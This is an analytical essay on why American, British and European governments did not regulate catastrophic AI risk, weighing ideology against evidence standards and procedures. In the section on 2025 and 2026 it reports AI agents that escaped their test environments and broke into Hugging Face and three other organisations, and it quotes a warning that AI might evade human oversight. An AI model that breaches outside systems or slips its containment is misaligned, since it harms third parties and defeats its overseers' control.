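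Officials did require less evidence for these benefits than for an AI catastrophe, but that may be because strategy papers have looser standards, not because of ideology. Consultancies also had clients who would pay for estimates of AI's benefits, so ministries could easily find such figures, while few people were producing estimates of catastrophic harm. The Commission also relied on thin evidence of harm when it proposed to ban subliminal manipulation. Its officials may have been more comfortable with familiar claims than with unfamiliar ones, whether about benefits or harms.

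### Different governments with the same gap

If attitudes to regulation caused the inaction on catastrophic risk, governments with different attitudes should have acted differently. Before 2023 they all did much the same:

| Government | Attitude to regulating AI | Main approach to present harms | Binding measure against AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| US under Obama, 2016 | Open to specific rules | Existing regulators, research | None |
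| US under Trump, 2017–2021 | Wary of new rules | Told agencies to avoid unnecessary ones | None |
| US under Biden, 2021–2022 | More open to rules | Non-binding principles on civil rights | None |
| UK, 2021–2022 | "Pro-innovation" | Existing regulators, common principles | None |
| EU, 2018–2022 | Willing to legislate | Proposed a law with some bans | None |

Attitudes to regulation explain fairly well how governments handled present harms. The EU was the most willing to legislate and proposed a law, while Trump's officials were wary of new rules and told agencies to hold back. But these differences cannot explain why all five took no binding action on catastrophic risk. The cause must be something they had in common, or several causes that happened to produce the same result.

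Shared procedures probably do not explain why the American, British and European governments all left out catastrophic AI risk, because their procedures were not very similar. The American draft memo of January 2020 put general AI out of scope, the British paper of 2022 asked for clear evidence of real risk, and the European proposal followed the structure of product-safety law. It would be quite a coincidence if three different sets of rules had each kept out the same subject. It is more likely that few officials in any of these governments cared enough about AI catastrophe to overcome whichever obstacle they met.

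Governments that disagreed about regulation may also have shared a belief in technological leadership. According to Bareis and Katzenbach, the Trump administration's stance on AI differed substantially from its predecessor's, but the Biden administration continued the story of national leadership. A Biden-era document from June 2021 says that American prosperity "hinges on foundational investments in our technological leadership". French and German leaders told similar stories. Bareis and Katzenbach did not study Obama's White House, the British government or the European Commission, although the Commission used the same language of global competition. A shared commitment to leadership could therefore explain the common result, and comparing these governments cannot rule out that explanation.

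The five rows are also not independent cases, because the United States, the United Kingdom and most EU countries endorsed the same OECD principles on AI in 2019, and officials read one another's strategies.

Another reason ideology is hard to detect before 2023 may be that political parties had not yet divided much over AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied the period from 2019 to 2022, when American state legislatures considered about 150 bills on AI. They surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states and examined how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed laws on particular uses of AI. Both parties supported much of this early legislation, partly because nobody had yet settled what kind of issue AI was. Sponsors could present a bill as a matter of insurance or employment, say, and avoid subjects on which the parties already disagreed. The parties divided more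 once lobbyists became better organised and legislators began to consider stronger measures.

Only about 2% of invited legislators took part in the survey, and the case studies cover only bills that passed, which makes agreement look more common than it was. Still, the findings fit the idea that parties had no reason to fight restrictions aimed at catastrophic risk when nobody had proposed any. The table shows how governments behaved when hardly anyone was calling for licensing or limits on training, and they might have divided sharply over a concrete proposal.

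### Whether expert evidence won legislators' attention

The claim that officials were waiting for evidence assumes that evidence would have moved them. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested a small part of this assumption. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy and invite them to a webinar. Each office received one of six versions at random. The versions combined one of three kinds of content with one of two frames:

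- **Content:** a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only some background on the think tank, which served as the control.
- **Frame:** technological competition, or the ethical implications of AI.

One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether anyone in the office clicked a link to further material, or registered for the webinar or attended it.

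Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control, and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories were just as effective as expert information. The increases are relative, so the difference in the number of offices may be tiny. About 2,430 offices received each kind of content. If 5% of the control group engaged, for example, that would be 122 offices, compared with 156 for expert information and 163 for stories. A gap of seven offices could easily arise by chance.

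The experiment is evidence against the idea that politicians attend to a technical subject mainly when experts supply facts about it. It also counts against part of the ideological explanation. Legislators in both parties engaged as much with emails about ethics as with emails about competition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). If a wish to beat China had dominated their thinking about AI, the emails on competition should have drawn more engagement.

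A legislator might click on a story out of curiosity and still demand data before voting to restrict a company. The recipients were also not the federal officials who wrote appraisal rules, and the emails concerned competition and ethics rather than catastrophe. Those topics reflected the wider debate. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, names economic, geopolitical and ethical frames as especially prominent in American AI policy.

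Similar experiments on other subjects have had mixed results. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials on substance use, of 5,946 to 11,212 emails each, though the researchers wrote only to lawmakers who already championed the issue. *Email outreach attracts the US policymakers’ attention to climate change*, by Loria, Pugel and colleagues, reports four trials in which a plain control message drew more clicks than messages using advocacy techniques. The effect of a story seems to depend on the subject and the audience.

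Schiff and Schiff's other results suggest a third cause, limited legislative capacity. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more with the emails overall. Offices with too few people to read about a new subject will neglect it regardless of their politics or the quality of the evidence.

### Responses in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 governments had more instruments than in 2022, including compute thresholds and public institutes that test AI models. They also had new evidence. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as AFP reported in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (August 2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to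 Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

A break-in is much less harmful than a catastrophe, but this evidence arguably met the standard officials had set beforehand, so continued inaction would support the ideological explanation. An agent that leaves its test environment and attacks another company is a "real, identifiable" risk, which is what the British paper of 2022 required. This is enough evidence to justify a rule on how developers contain their agents. It is weaker evidence that such systems could kill millions of people, which is still an inference.

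In September 2026, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*). About two weeks later, he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026).

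The American case is the best evidence for the ideological explanation. By early October 2026 Trump had not restored the reporting duty he revoked in 2025, even though it might have helped officials anticipate incidents like those of that summer. A lack of policy instruments cannot explain this. Competition with China is also a weak explanation, because the extra paperwork would barely reduce a seven-month lead.

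Even so, the accord shows that the administration did not ignore the problem. The Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required external audits, so Trump accepted part of what advocates of regulation had wanted, but did not make it legally binding. Some people in the industry also thought that rules were compatible with international rivalry. In the week of a summit between Trump and China's leaders, Chris Lehane of OpenAI proposed a global system for governing AI that could include China, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

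In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. Legislators had agreed on the rules more than two years before the break-ins, so the powers were not a response to those incidents. The powers do show that governments can accept binding rules on AI developers while still wanting to compete in AI.

By January 2026 the British government had the evidence and the means to collect more, but it had not legislated. Its AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it took office in 2024. In a debate on 8 January 2026 (Hansard, 2026), Lord Fairfax asked about a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that AI systems might "evade human oversight and control". The minister, Lord Leong, replied that governing AI would take "evidence-based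 foresight" and that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. He doubted that one bill could cover everything and wanted more evidence from academics and companies about what regulation was required.

Lord Clement-Jones asked whether regulating only at the point of use gave the developers of general AI "a free pass". Leong, answering for the government, said it was still working out at which level to regulate. Two weeks later another peer asked when the promised law on superintelligence would come. According to Hansard (2026), Leong gave no date and defended the existing approach partly by saying it "improves innovation". When Earl Russell asked how the government would keep people in control of autonomous systems, Leong spoke about the moon landing, Henry Ford and £500 million for British AI.

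These answers came before the summer's break-ins, but policy had not visibly changed afterwards. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

A Conservative government introduced the point-of-use approach in 2022 and Labour kept it, so differences between the parties do not explain the policy. A wish for growth that both parties share might explain it, and so might dependence on foreign companies. Leong told the Lords that American firms are the main providers of frontier models and that Britain had signed agreements with several developers to secure access. A minister who fears losing that access has a practical reason to avoid strict rules, whatever he believes about innovation.

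It is also early to judge the response to the break-ins. Only about twelve weeks passed between the attack on Hugging Face and early October, which gave governments enough time to announce a law but not to pass one.

### A mixed explanation and how to test it

The evidence tests and the ideology may have worked together. On this view, officials sincerely wanted evidence, but their commitment to innovation or national leadership affected how much they demanded and whether anybody looked for a policy instrument.

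American science policy shows how officials can agree on the need for evidence but disagree about what counts as evidence. Tran and colleagues recount that Biden's administration issued a memorandum in 2021 telling agencies to make "evidence-based decisions". Trump's administration withdrew it in 2025 and ordered agencies to rely on reproducible and transparent science. Although both standards sound neutral, an official could use a strict requirement for reproducible results to dismiss expert judgement about an event that has never happened. Tran and colleagues also cite research by Furnas and others, which found that only 5% of the scientific papers used by congressional committees and think tanks aligned with the two parties were cited by both sides.

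The chip export controls of October 2022 support the claim about instruments, because American officials found a workable instrument against China's military progress and made no similar effort against catastrophic risk. The neglect of monitoring is harder to explain on the mixed view, because a government that believed in a race should have been especially keen to measure AI progress.

The mixed view can also become impossible to disprove, because a defender can infer a government's commitment to innovation from the outcome, calling it weak if the government acted and strong if it did nothing. A fair test would first measure the commitment from speeches and budgets from before the decision, then predict how much evidence officials would ask for.

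Some cases already count against a simple ideological explanation. Vought tightened the American memo's conditions on evidence between January and November 2020, under the same president, so a change of ideology is unlikely to be the reason. Biden's administration was still committed to American leadership in AI when it introduced the reporting duty in 2023. Its officials had become more willing to act, though their beliefs about leadership had apparently not changed much.

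Government archives could provide a stronger test. Serious drafts of a licence or a reporting duty from before 2023 would support the procedural explanation if officials dropped them because they could not define which systems to cover, and the ideological explanation if officials dropped them because of objections about growth or China. If there are no drafts, the record would be equally consistent with ideology and with a lack of interest.

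A government could also test the claim by announcing what evidence would lead it to impose a binding rule on AI developers. If a government strongly committed to innovation did this and then imposed the rule when the evidence arrived, that would show its ideology had not made the standard impossible to meet. Leong offered no such threshold in January 2026.
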